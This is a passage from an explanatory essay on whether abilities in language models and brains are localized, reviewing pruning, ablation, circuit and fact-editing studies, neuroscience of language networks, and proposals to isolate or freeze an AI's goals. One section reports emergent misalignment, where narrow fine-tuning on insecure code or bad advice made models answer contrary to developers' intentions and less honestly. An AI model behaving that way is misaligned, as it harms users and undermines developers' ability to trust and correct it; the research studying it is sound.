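The emoticon edit doesn't show whether larger abilities, such as writing code or reasoning about other people, also depend on specific parts of a model. Other researchers have looked for such parts in models with up to 90 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the model in the emoticon experiment. Some disable parts of a model and see what fails. Others rewrite parts, trace the steps that lead to an answer, or train the model on one narrow subject and see what else changes.

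### Pruning away the ability to code

In his post *LLM Modularity* (2023), the independent researcher Nicky Pochinkov tried to remove language models' ability to predict computer code while keeping their ability to predict other text, and then tried to do the opposite. He used OPT and Galactica, two families of models from Meta. He removed a few neurons at a time, starting with those that were much more active on one kind of text than on the other, and measured accuracy on both kinds after each cut. His measure of separability runs from 0 per cent, when a model loses both abilities at the same rate, to 100 per cent, when it loses all of one before any of the other.

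Larger models scored about 65 to 75 per cent on separating code from general text, and smaller ones about 45 to 65. Separating Python from programming in general was much harder, with scores of 20 to 35 per cent for larger models and 0 to 20 for smaller ones. The 2022 replication team had guessed that modularity should increase with model size. These scores fit that guess, although Pochinkov considered the increase slight for separating code from general text.

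Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, refined the method. They worked mainly with feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately, unlike attention heads. They gave each neuron a score:

score = average size of its activation on code / average size of its activation on other text

They removed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores for the rest and repeated the process. In the largest OPT model they used, which has 6.7 billion parameters, cutting accuracy on code by about 80 per cent reduced accuracy on general text by 20 per cent. Cutting accuracy on code by 35 per cent reduced accuracy on general text by about 5 per cent.

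The side effects look worse when measured by loss. By the time the model's loss on code had risen by 6 bits per token, its loss on general text had risen by 1 bit per token, which means it typically gave each correct token of that text half the probability it had given before.

| Model | Dropout in training | Largest gap when pruning feed-forward neurons | Largest gap when pruning attention neurons |
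|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Each gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, but the models trained with it had more specialised feed-forward neurons, which fits Filan and colleagues' results for image classifiers. The four language models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

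The same method worked on a behaviour, writing toxic comments. Pochinkov and Schoots removed half a per cent each of Llama-2-7B's feed-forward and attention neurons, choosing those most active on toxic comments. The share of toxic comments in the model's output fell from 1.5 per cent to zero, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 33.6 to 33.0.

They did not measure how much retraining would bring a lost ability back. This matters because when Michaud and colleagues retrained their small Llama model after pruning, targeted pruning had no advantage over random pruning. A model may look more modular just after losing some neurons than it would after a little retraining.

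Pochinkov and others also studied the language model Mistral 7B and an image classifier in *Modularity in Transformers* (2024). They found clusters of task-specific neurons, with varying overlap between related tasks. Some of this pattern also appeared in models with random weights. Code and prose consist of different tokens, so even an untrained network will have some neurons that happen to respond more to one than to the other.

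### Units for language, arithmetic and social reasoning

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences with its activity when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. They used 240 of each and recorded every number in the output of every layer. They called each of these numbers a unit, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them. They then set to zero the units that best distinguished sentences from strings of made-up words.

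They did this to ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Disabling 0.125 per cent of the units, or about 160 in the Llama model, clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. With 1 per cent disabled, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool" after "The quick brown fox" instead of continuing with "jumps over the lazy dog".

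These units are not the kind of separate language module an engineer would want. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't do any task posed in words, because it can't understand the question. Disabling them therefore can't show whether the model's other abilities are intact.

The team also looked for units specialised in demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. To find units specialised in social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Disabling the reasoning units lowered performance more on harder mathematical problems, as expected, in only three of the ten models. Disabling the social units had the expected effect in four.

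A larger study raised doubts about even these successes. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In separate trials, they disabled the 1 per cent of units that the comparison selected, the least active 1 per cent, and a random 1 per cent. Disabling the selected units did not cause significantly more damage than disabling the other two groups on any of six tests. On a set of mathematical problems, disabling the least active units caused the most damage. Disabling the "arithmetic" units also hurt social reasoning more than disabling the "social" units did.

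These models may have no separate parts for mathematics and social reasoning, or the test may have picked the wrong units. The test used only ten pairs of stories, and its arithmetic covered only addition and subtraction. Jamaa and colleagues also looked only at the output of each layer, so they could have missed specialised neurons inside the layers. They scored the answers that models wrote, while AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared the probabilities of candidate answers, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

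### Why disabling parts can mislead

Setting a unit to zero can cause damage unrelated to the unit's function. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 19 and 21, and the next layer subtracts 20 before using it, leaving a small signal between −1 and 1. Setting the unit to zero changes that signal to −20, far outside the usual range, and many abilities may fail at once. Setting the unit to its average of 20 would remove only the signal.

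Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and zeroing one of these units is especially harmful. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that this could explain the effect of zeroing the language units. A comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, since a random sample contains few units with such large activations.

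This criticism is only partly convincing. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the activations vary. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, so the ranking doesn't favour units simply because their activations are large. But if such a unit makes the list, zeroing it will exaggerate the list's importance. The problem affects Pochinkov's feed-forward neurons less, because their activations are usually close to zero already.

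Backup components cause the opposite error. If two components can each retrieve a fact, and the second acts only when the first is inactive, disabling either one alone has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Pochinkov found apparent backups in 2023, which is one reason he removed neurons in small steps and reassessed the remaining ones after each step. In one of his trials, the toxicity of a model's comments fell after the first removals and then rose as he removed more neurons, perhaps because of a similar mechanism.

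An average score may not show whether an ablation destroyed one skill or slightly weakened many. If a test covers 100 skills equally, destroying one lowers the average by 1 per cent of its value, and so does weakening all 100 by 1 per cent. The first result would be excellent evidence for a module, while the second would be evidence against one.

Even a clean result shows only that a part is necessary. The language units are necessary for solving an arithmetic word problem, but they may not do any of the arithmetic. To find out whether a part is *sufficient*, an investigator has to keep it and disable everything else.

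### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues took this second approach. They define a circuit as the smallest set of connections between a model's components that is enough to perform a task. One task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". They ran the model on this phrase, but replaced the signals on every connection outside the proposed circuit with signals from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still predicted "are", the circuit was enough for the task. This method also avoids the problem with zeros, because the replacement signals come from normal text.

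They measured success as

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

where the corrupted score is the model's score when all the signals come from the wrong sentence. If the full model favours plural verbs by 0.8, the corrupted model favours singular ones by 0.8 and the circuit favours plural ones by 0.56, faithfulness is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached this level.

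Researchers found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as giving the plural of an invented word. The other five required knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple. The circuits were small. On average, the circuit for matching verbs to subjects used 0.7 per cent of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects used 3 per cent.

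If the models had a grammar module, the circuits for different grammatical tasks should share most of their connections. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.15 for two tasks about form and 0.11 for a task about form paired with one of the other type. When two circuits are the same size, 0.11 means that each shares about a fifth of its connections with the other. Two random circuits, each containing 2 per cent of a model's connections, would score about 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance, but there is little sign of a distinct grammar region.

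A different comparison gave more support to the idea of separate systems. When Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another, circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on tasks that required knowledge or reasoning, and vice versa. This result is compatible with the low overlap between circuits if the few connections they share are among the most important, because the overlap score counts every connection equally.

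### Editing facts where they don't seem to be stored

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that if a model stores a fact in a particular place, that is the best place to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The investigator then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most should be the ones that carry the fact.

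To change a fact, they used ROME, a method that alters one table of weights in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city. ROME's inventors had chosen early-to-middle layers because tracing located facts there on average. But tracing often located individual facts in other layers, and it did not predict where an edit would work. In the layer ROME normally uses, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

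The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to just 94.8 per cent. These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. On average, they achieved over 96 per cent of the maximum possible change in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But that ease is also evidence against a single storage place, because it seems that a model's answer can be overridden at almost any point on the way to its output.

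Hase and colleagues found a relationship only when they changed the editing problem to resemble tracing, by training the model to give the *correct* answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

The 2026 emoticon edit fits this pattern, since LoRA did better without first locating anything when it had enough examples. Successfully changing a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the investigator has found its source.

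### Shared pathways and a common channel

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reconstructed the intermediate steps between a prompt and the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the public uses. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that the same prompt in three different languages used similar circuits. Csordás and colleagues' small networks, which learned two adders instead of one, lacked this kind of reuse.

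The tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they describe come from these successes. Tidy computations are presumably easier to trace than tangled ones. If so, the successes make the model look more organised than it is, and we can't tell from them how often Claude reuses a circuit.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible common channel in language models. Global workspace theory holds that a small amount of information in the human brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts planning a shopping trip, which a person can describe, with adjusting posture, which usually happens unnoticed.

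Bownds (2026) explains the Jacobian lens, the new tool behind the finding, in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* The lens measures how each internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the representations of these concepts lie in a band of intermediate layers.

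A common channel could make a system more modular. Ten specialised parts that communicate directly can have up to 45 connections, but they need only ten if they all communicate through one channel. Each part could then change internally without affecting the others, as long as it kept sending the same kind of message. However, an error in the channel could spread to every part.

Language models already include a channel of this sort in their standard design, since each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. The workspace finding adds that a particular portion of this traffic has a special role in reporting and reasoning. But the lens is designed to detect concepts that affect the model's words, so parts might also exchange information in forms that it misses. Because it averages over contexts, it could also miss a signal that makes a word more likely in some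 contexts and less likely in others.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning provides evidence about dispositions, such as honesty or a willingness to cause harm. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write computer code with security flaws. The models also became misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, meaning that they behaved contrary to their developers' intentions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is evidence against the models having separate parts for each subject, because training them to give bad answers on one subject should then have mostly affected that subject.

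Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, according to the review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). One of the largest models researchers have tested this way is Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

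These results count against a division by subject, but they don't show that the disposition is spread throughout the model. The review also describes a case in which a single rank-one adapter caused emergent misalignment. Such an adapter reads one direction and writes one, about the smallest change LoRA can make to a layer. A disposition could therefore be compact and still affect the model's behavior on every subject.

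Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for a shared mechanism. Narrow training shifted models' activations in similar directions for prompts on the trained subject and for unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. But the misalignment was uneven across questions, and they could partly predict which questions would be affected from the models' activations before training. One uniform switch wouldn't explain this unevenness by itself, though the same switch could have different effects on different questions.

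In the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers partly repaired the misaligned model by pushing its activations along a direction that represented honesty in the original model. This raised the honesty score to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, depending on the version of the method, which was well above the original model's score. The rate of misaligned answers fell only by about half, to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. So honesty seems at least partly separate from whatever else the narrow training changed.

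Wentworth asked whether an AI system's goals are located in a particular part of it. Emergent misalignment makes it more plausible that models have some general disposition that could be located, since one small change can affect behaviour on many subjects. But the editing experiments on GPT-J showed that an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the model stores the original information. A rank-one adapter that causes misalignment may likewise override a model's usual dispositions without revealing where they are.

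### Which abilities look local

Some of the clearest results concern grammar. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons in a 32-layer model that seemed most important for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They made up 1.1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the next predicted word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons.

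In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in English across seven models. For each phenomenon, they found the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished correct sentences from incorrect ones. Different types of agreement, such as between subject and verb, used the same units. This is more sharing than Hanna and colleagues found between circuits for different grammatical tasks, but the studies don't necessarily conflict, because two circuits can include the same units but use different connections.

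Natural languages are partly separable too. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), disabling a shared core of parameters disrupted every language, while disabling parameters specific to one language caused smaller and more selective damage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that disabling the neurons most important to Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, while disabling those most important to English had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. Most models seem to have some language-specific structure, but which language looks more separate depends on how a neuron's importance is measured. A different measure reversed the asymmetry between Chinese and English.

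| Ability | Finest level at which it shows up | Separation from other abilities | Largest model in the main studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing fluent text | 1 per cent of units or fewer | Poor, since every verbal task depends on it | 13 billion parameters |
| Writing code | Neurons scattered across the layers | Partial | 7 billion |
| Mathematical and social reasoning | No consistent set of units | Not shown | 90 billion |
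| Individual facts | Groups of layers that differ from fact to fact | Edits work in almost any layer | 6 billion |
| Harmful dispositions | Possibly a single direction | Partial from honesty, but not confined to one subject | 70 billion |

The abilities that separate best are mostly those whose text looks different. Code and prose contain different tokens, as do Chinese and English, and disabling neurons partly separates each pair. Python looks much like other programming languages, and pruning separates it from them poorly. Stories about false beliefs use much the same vocabulary as stories about outdated photographs, and the units that distinguish them have no consistent effect on social reasoning.

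Many of the neurons may therefore be specialised for kinds of text rather than for skills. Herbst and colleagues found experts with narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, which suggests the same. Pochinkov and Schoots themselves asked whether their pruning removed a model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text formatted as code. One could test this by pruning a model until it can no longer predict code, then asking it to find the flaw in an algorithm described in plain English.

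## What brains suggest about localized and distributed function

Brains are the usual example of an intelligence that evolved to be modular. They also test the prediction that modular environments produce modular systems, since evolution had far longer than any AI developer to fit them to a world of separable parts. Neuroscientists broadly agree that some regions of the human brain specialize, but they disagree about how much those regions do alone. A specialized region can still depend on the regions around it.

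### Fodor's modules

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor set a demanding standard for mental modules, listing nine features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). A module deals with a narrow subject, runs automatically, works fast and produces fairly simple outputs. The rest of the mind can't access its intermediate steps. It has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth feature, which Fodor considered more or less essential, is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system uses only its inputs and its own stored information, even if the person knows something that contradicts its output.

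Visual illusions are the classic example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. Fodor argued that perception and language work this way but that reasoning and forming beliefs do not. Later writers used a looser definition of a module and applied it to the whole mind.

Even perception doesn't fully meet Fodor's standard. When a cough (*) replaces the first sound of a word in "The *eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel". If the sentence ends with "orange" instead, they hear "peel". Their knowledge of axles and oranges seems to affect what they hear. People who see one flash and hear two beeps often report two flashes.

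An auditor could find everything that might influence an encapsulated part's output by checking the part's inputs and its own memory. A brain region's stronger response to faces than to other things doesn't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a function that happens to use local circuitry from one that is strongly localized, meaning that the circuitry serves nothing else. Most of the evidence from neuroscience is about such preferences and strong localization. Little of it is about encapsulation, which is unlikely in language models anyway because their components share a running total.

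### Regions for faces and language

Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) credits Nancy Kanwisher with first identifying the fusiform face area, a region specialized for recognising faces. Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence, since some people lose only the ability to recognise faces (prosopagnosia), and others lose only colour vision or the ability to see motion.

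A single deficit can be misleading, since a patient might recognise chairs but not faces simply because faces are harder to recognise. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, which difficulty alone can't explain. In a double dissociation, one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse.

The most detailed case for localization concerns language. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of brain areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to speech, writing and sign language during both comprehension and production. Researchers find these areas by using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to compare responses to sentences and made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same comparison on language models.

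The network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any other input or task tested, including music, arithmetic and reasoning about other people's thoughts. It responds little or not at all to computer code. People whose brain damage is mostly confined to these areas lose language (aphasia) but can still do mathematics, reason and understand what others are thinking. Researchers can test for this separation by giving people with aphasia pictures or sums, but AlKhamissi and colleagues couldn't test language models this way.

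Fedorenko and colleagues argue that older studies missed this network because they averaged scans from different people. The areas vary in position from person to person, and they lie next to areas with other functions. If a language area and an arithmetic area sit side by side, but swap places in half of people, the averaged scan will show two spots that respond equally to both tasks, even though each person has a separate area for each task.

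The network's boundaries match the everyday concept of language fairly well, but its internal divisions don't match linguists' concepts. Grammar and word meaning, which many theories assign to separate systems, both engage every area of the network. The areas also respond as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a coherent story, so following a story must depend on other networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the selective loss of grammar as a standard example of a dissociation, but Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence against such a selective loss. A brain could therefore have real parts without having the parts a linguist would look for, and the same could be true of an AI system.

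### The case against a language network

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject this account. They first object that the method is circular, because researchers define the network as whatever responds to language and then present its response to language as a finding.

Part of this objection is easy to answer. Fedorenko and colleagues used one part of each person's data to find the areas and another part to measure their responses, so chance fluctuations couldn't create the selectivity. The definition also doesn't guarantee a weak response to arithmetic or music. An area in the angular gyrus passed the sentence test and was originally counted as part of the network, but the researchers later dropped it because it also responded to meaningful pictures and had weaker connections to the other areas. Membership in the network therefore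 doesn't depend on the sentence test alone, though a critic could reply that a network will always look selective if its defenders remove the areas that aren't.

A better answer is to find the network without a language test. According to Stanford (2026), Cory Shain and Fedorenko looked for regions whose activity rises and falls together, using 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain’s Language Network* (2026) reports that the network appeared even when Shain and Fedorenko used only scans from tasks unrelated to language. An earlier study, *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*, also started from correlated activity and then found that its candidate network responded selectively to meaningful sentences.

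Drijvers and colleagues also blame averaging, but within a single brain. Suppose half the points in a region become more active for verbs than for nouns, and the other half become less active by the same amount. The region's average response is the same for both, so the region seems unrelated to the distinction, even though its pattern of activity differs between nouns and verbs. Drijvers and colleagues argue that studies of particular kinds of linguistic information find them across the whole brain. In their view, the supposed language areas are hubs that coordinate a changing set of other regions and also take part in other tasks.

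Finding information in a region doesn't prove that language depends on it, however. Judging the meaning of pictures, for example, activates the language network to some degree, but people with severe aphasia can still do it, so the activity is evidently not necessary for the task. The hub theory also has trouble explaining the patients who lose language but keep mathematics, since damage to hubs that serve many tasks should impair many tasks.

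The two sides disagree less about anatomy than their titles suggest. The Debrief reports that a team including Fedorenko scanned 772 people and found 17 more regions involved in comprehension, some of them in the cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. Together, the language regions take up about 5 per cent of the brain's volume. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* also describes several specialized networks, each with parts in many areas of the cortex, often side by side. A function can be spread over the brain and still use only a small, dedicated part of it, so a search for one compact region would miss such a module.

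People usually recover quickly from small injuries to the network, and lasting problems tend to require extensive damage, which suggests some redundancy. Disabling one small part at a time could therefore make the network look unimportant, as can happen in language models when backup components compensate for a disabled one.

### One decision, recorded across a mouse's brain

Functional MRI blurs together the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Recordings from individual neurons show more distributed activity, at least in mice. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, trained 139 mice on one task. A picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received a drop of water if it chose correctly and heard a burst of noise if it didn't.

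*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports on 699 probe insertions covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, some of which combined the signals of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 regions.

| Signal | When the team measured it | Where it appeared |
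|---|---|---|
| Side of the picture | First 100 milliseconds after it appeared | Mainly visual areas, with some in the midbrain and hindbrain |
| Coming choice | Last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved | Cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Reward or error | First 200 milliseconds after feedback | Nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | From just before the movement until a second after it began | 163 of 201 regions |

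Signals that usually occur together are hard to tell apart. The mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials, so an investigator could guess the picture's side correctly about 81 per cent of the time from a region that carried only the choice. The team therefore also compared trials that differed in only one respect. On this stricter test, 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side of the picture and 4 per cent to the coming choice. So although the choice signal appeared in many regions, few neurons carried it.

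Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that much of the reward signal may reflect licking and not the reward itself. Mice lick up the water they receive as a reward, and during rewards many regions showed a rhythm of about ten cycles per second that closely followed the licking.

They conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a few systems are responsible for a behaviour like this one. Recordings alone cannot support that conclusion. The choice signals appeared before the movement and at similar times in many regions, as one would expect if all those regions took part in the decision. But a region could also receive signals about a decision it did not help produce. The same paper cites experiments in which silencing regions that carried decision signals sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

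A defender of localization can also point to fruit flies. According to *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain*, researchers can trigger courtship, aggression or egg laying by activating small, defined clusters of neurons. Walking often involves activity far beyond the circuits needed to produce it, so widespread activity during a behavior does not rule out a small set of causes.

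The mouse recordings fit Fodor's division between perception and central systems fairly well. Information about the picture reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, and two further visual areas after 57 and 78. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120 milliseconds, when those regions also carried signals about the choice. The early steps resemble a pipeline of separate stages, while the decision seems to involve much of the brain. If AI systems are similar, an auditor might find separate parts for reading the input but not for deciding what to do, and the decisions are usually the greater concern.

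### The Donkey Kong transistors

Nobody knows in advance what a brain's real parts are, so it's hard to tell whether a method has found them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the chip in an early Atari games console. The chip is modular, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions.

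"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated all 3,510 transistors in a chip and removed them one at a time, checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. Removing any of a few stopped only Donkey Kong or only Space Invaders, so a researcher who inferred a transistor's function from what failed without it would wrongly conclude that those few were specialized for one game.

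No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two digits. Suppose one of them carries a digit when a sum exceeds 127, and of the three games, only Donkey Kong computes such a large sum while starting up. Removing that transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, although its function has nothing to do with the game, and it might well matter to a fourth game.

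Other methods also produced plausible but misleading results. Several transistors were more or less active depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neurons in visual areas might be, although none had a direct connection with brightness. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring found several types, some with recognisable roles, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. These groups reflected real structure but didn't explain how the chip computes.

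The study suggests another way to interpret the failed searches for separate abilities in language models. Like the games, mathematics and social reasoning may be categories of behaviour that draw on the same underlying parts. If a model's real modules do things like compare two items or keep track of a position in a list, disabling units chosen by subject would give the kind of weak and inconsistent results that Jamaa and colleagues found. Such results can't rule out modules, but they don't support them either, because a thoroughly tangled model would produce much the same results.

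Larger lesions might have worked better. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a hypothetical researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with no picture have damaged video cards. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't count this as understanding. It might be enough for an auditor, since knowing which component to remove can be useful even if nobody can explain how it works.

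Jonas and Kording also discuss the comparison's limits. Their chip is small and has little of the redundancy found in brains, and they think a large mammal's brain has far more specialized parts. For the language network, selective responses, correlated activity and patients' deficits all point to roughly the same areas, so the evidence doesn't rest on lesions alone. The case for a face area could be more vulnerable, because a patient who can't recognise faces might have lost a general skill that recognising faces requires more than recognising other objects does, such as distinguishing very similar shapes.

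### Why brains might be more modular than trained networks

Even a thoroughly modular brain would not show that AI systems will become modular, because brains work under constraints that artificial networks mostly lack. Wiring is the clearest example. Brains need space and energy for their connections, especially long ones, whereas every link in a fully connected artificial layer takes the same amount of computation. This should make brains more modular, as penalizing connections did in Clune and colleagues' simulations. But wiring can't fully explain the language network, whose main areas lie in different lobes and rely on long fibres. If only wiring mattered, one would expect those areas to be next to each other.

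Neurons also use energy whenever they fire, while ordinary AI training doesn't penalize a network for its activity. The theorem about heat and humidity suggests this matters, since an energy penalty was one of its assumptions. Brains also have more varied parts. Jonas and Kording note that the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, while the units in an artificial layer are usually identical before training. Cells with different chemistry will suit different jobs, so some specialization is likely whatever the animal has to learn. But specialized cells can still be densely connected, so this variety is a weaker reason to expect modules.

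Development probably pushes in the same direction. Before an animal learns much, its eyes and ears already send signals to different parts of the brain, and a growing brain can adjust local circuits more easily than it can reroute long fibres. In Csordás and colleagues' networks, the position of the inputs and outputs largely determined which weights were shared, even when two operations were identical. A brain that starts with separate inputs for sight and sound might become divided for the same reason. However, when a young child suffers damage to the left hemisphere, a language network can develop in the right one with no noticeable effect on the child's language, according to Fedorenko and colleagues. The separation of language from other functions therefore seems more robust than its location in the brain.

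Artificial networks could help to separate these causes. An investigator can train a network on tasks that neuroscientists give to animals or people, such as recognising both faces and objects, without a penalty for wiring or energy use and without a developmental plan. If distinct parts for faces and objects still formed, the tasks alone would be enough to produce them. If they formed only after the investigator added a biological constraint, that constraint would be the better explanation. The comparison would require many networks, since the outcome can depend on the starting weights.

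Brains and language models also differ in how much their environments varied, which is the difference the prediction depends on. Brains evolved while climates, food and competitors changed, whereas a language model trains on a nearly fixed mixture of text. If varying goals produce modules, brains should be more modular than language models. But nerve fibres and signals also use material and energy, and a brain has to grow from a single cell. These constraints could also have made brains modular, so we can't tell how much changing environments contributed. The modularity of brains is therefore weak evidence that varied training alone would make an AI system modular.

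## Attempts to train modules into a network

An AI developer has more control over a network than natural selection has over a brain, because the developer chooses the architecture, the loss and which weights each training example can update. If varied training doesn't produce modules, the developer can try to build them in.

### A module for the goal

The 2022 team behind the failed retina replication hoped to train an agent with a separate part for its goal. The agent would move around a small two-dimensional world, and its objective would keep changing during training but always require the same navigation skills. If the theory of varying goals is right, one part of the agent should come to hold the current objective while the rest handles navigation. The team thought a connection cost might also be necessary.

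They then sketched how this might make a powerful AI system safe. Developers would train the system while it was too weak to do harm or trick them, find the part that held its goals and freeze that part's weights. They would then train the rest to be far more capable, in a way that always favoured keeping the frozen goals over developing new ones. The team strongly doubted that this would work, and offered it only to show why research on modularity might matter.

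There are good reasons for their doubt. If the agent can observe its current objective, as in the retina task with a cue, one set of weights can serve every objective, and no part has to store a goal. Also, even if a part's weights are frozen, later training can change what its inputs represent. Suppose the frozen part gives a high score whenever a certain unit is active, and that unit responds to people being safe. If later training changes what activates the unit, the system will pursue something else.

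Wentworth's 2022 proposal to "retarget the search" starts from an already trained system. He expected capable systems to contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and returns a plan. A developer would use interpretability tools to find this process and the place where it reads its goal. The developer would then find the system's internal concept for a better goal, such as following a person's instructions, and write it into that place.

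This requires a search process separate from its goal, and a system could behave competently without one. It might rely on a large collection of habits, or on many small searches, each with its own target. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't even rule out a lookup table. The developer would also have trouble confirming success, because the new "goal" might just override the real one in the situations the developer tested, as with the edited facts in GPT-J.

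### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

A more direct approach is to decide in advance where a network will learn something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how training updates the weights. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in w = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

where w is a weight, L is the loss on one example and η sets the size of the step. The mask, m, is 1 if that example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. If m is always 1, this is ordinary gradient descent. In practice, Cloud and colleagues usually blocked the learning signal at the outputs of chosen units, so that it never reached the weights behind them. The network still uses all its units to make each prediction.

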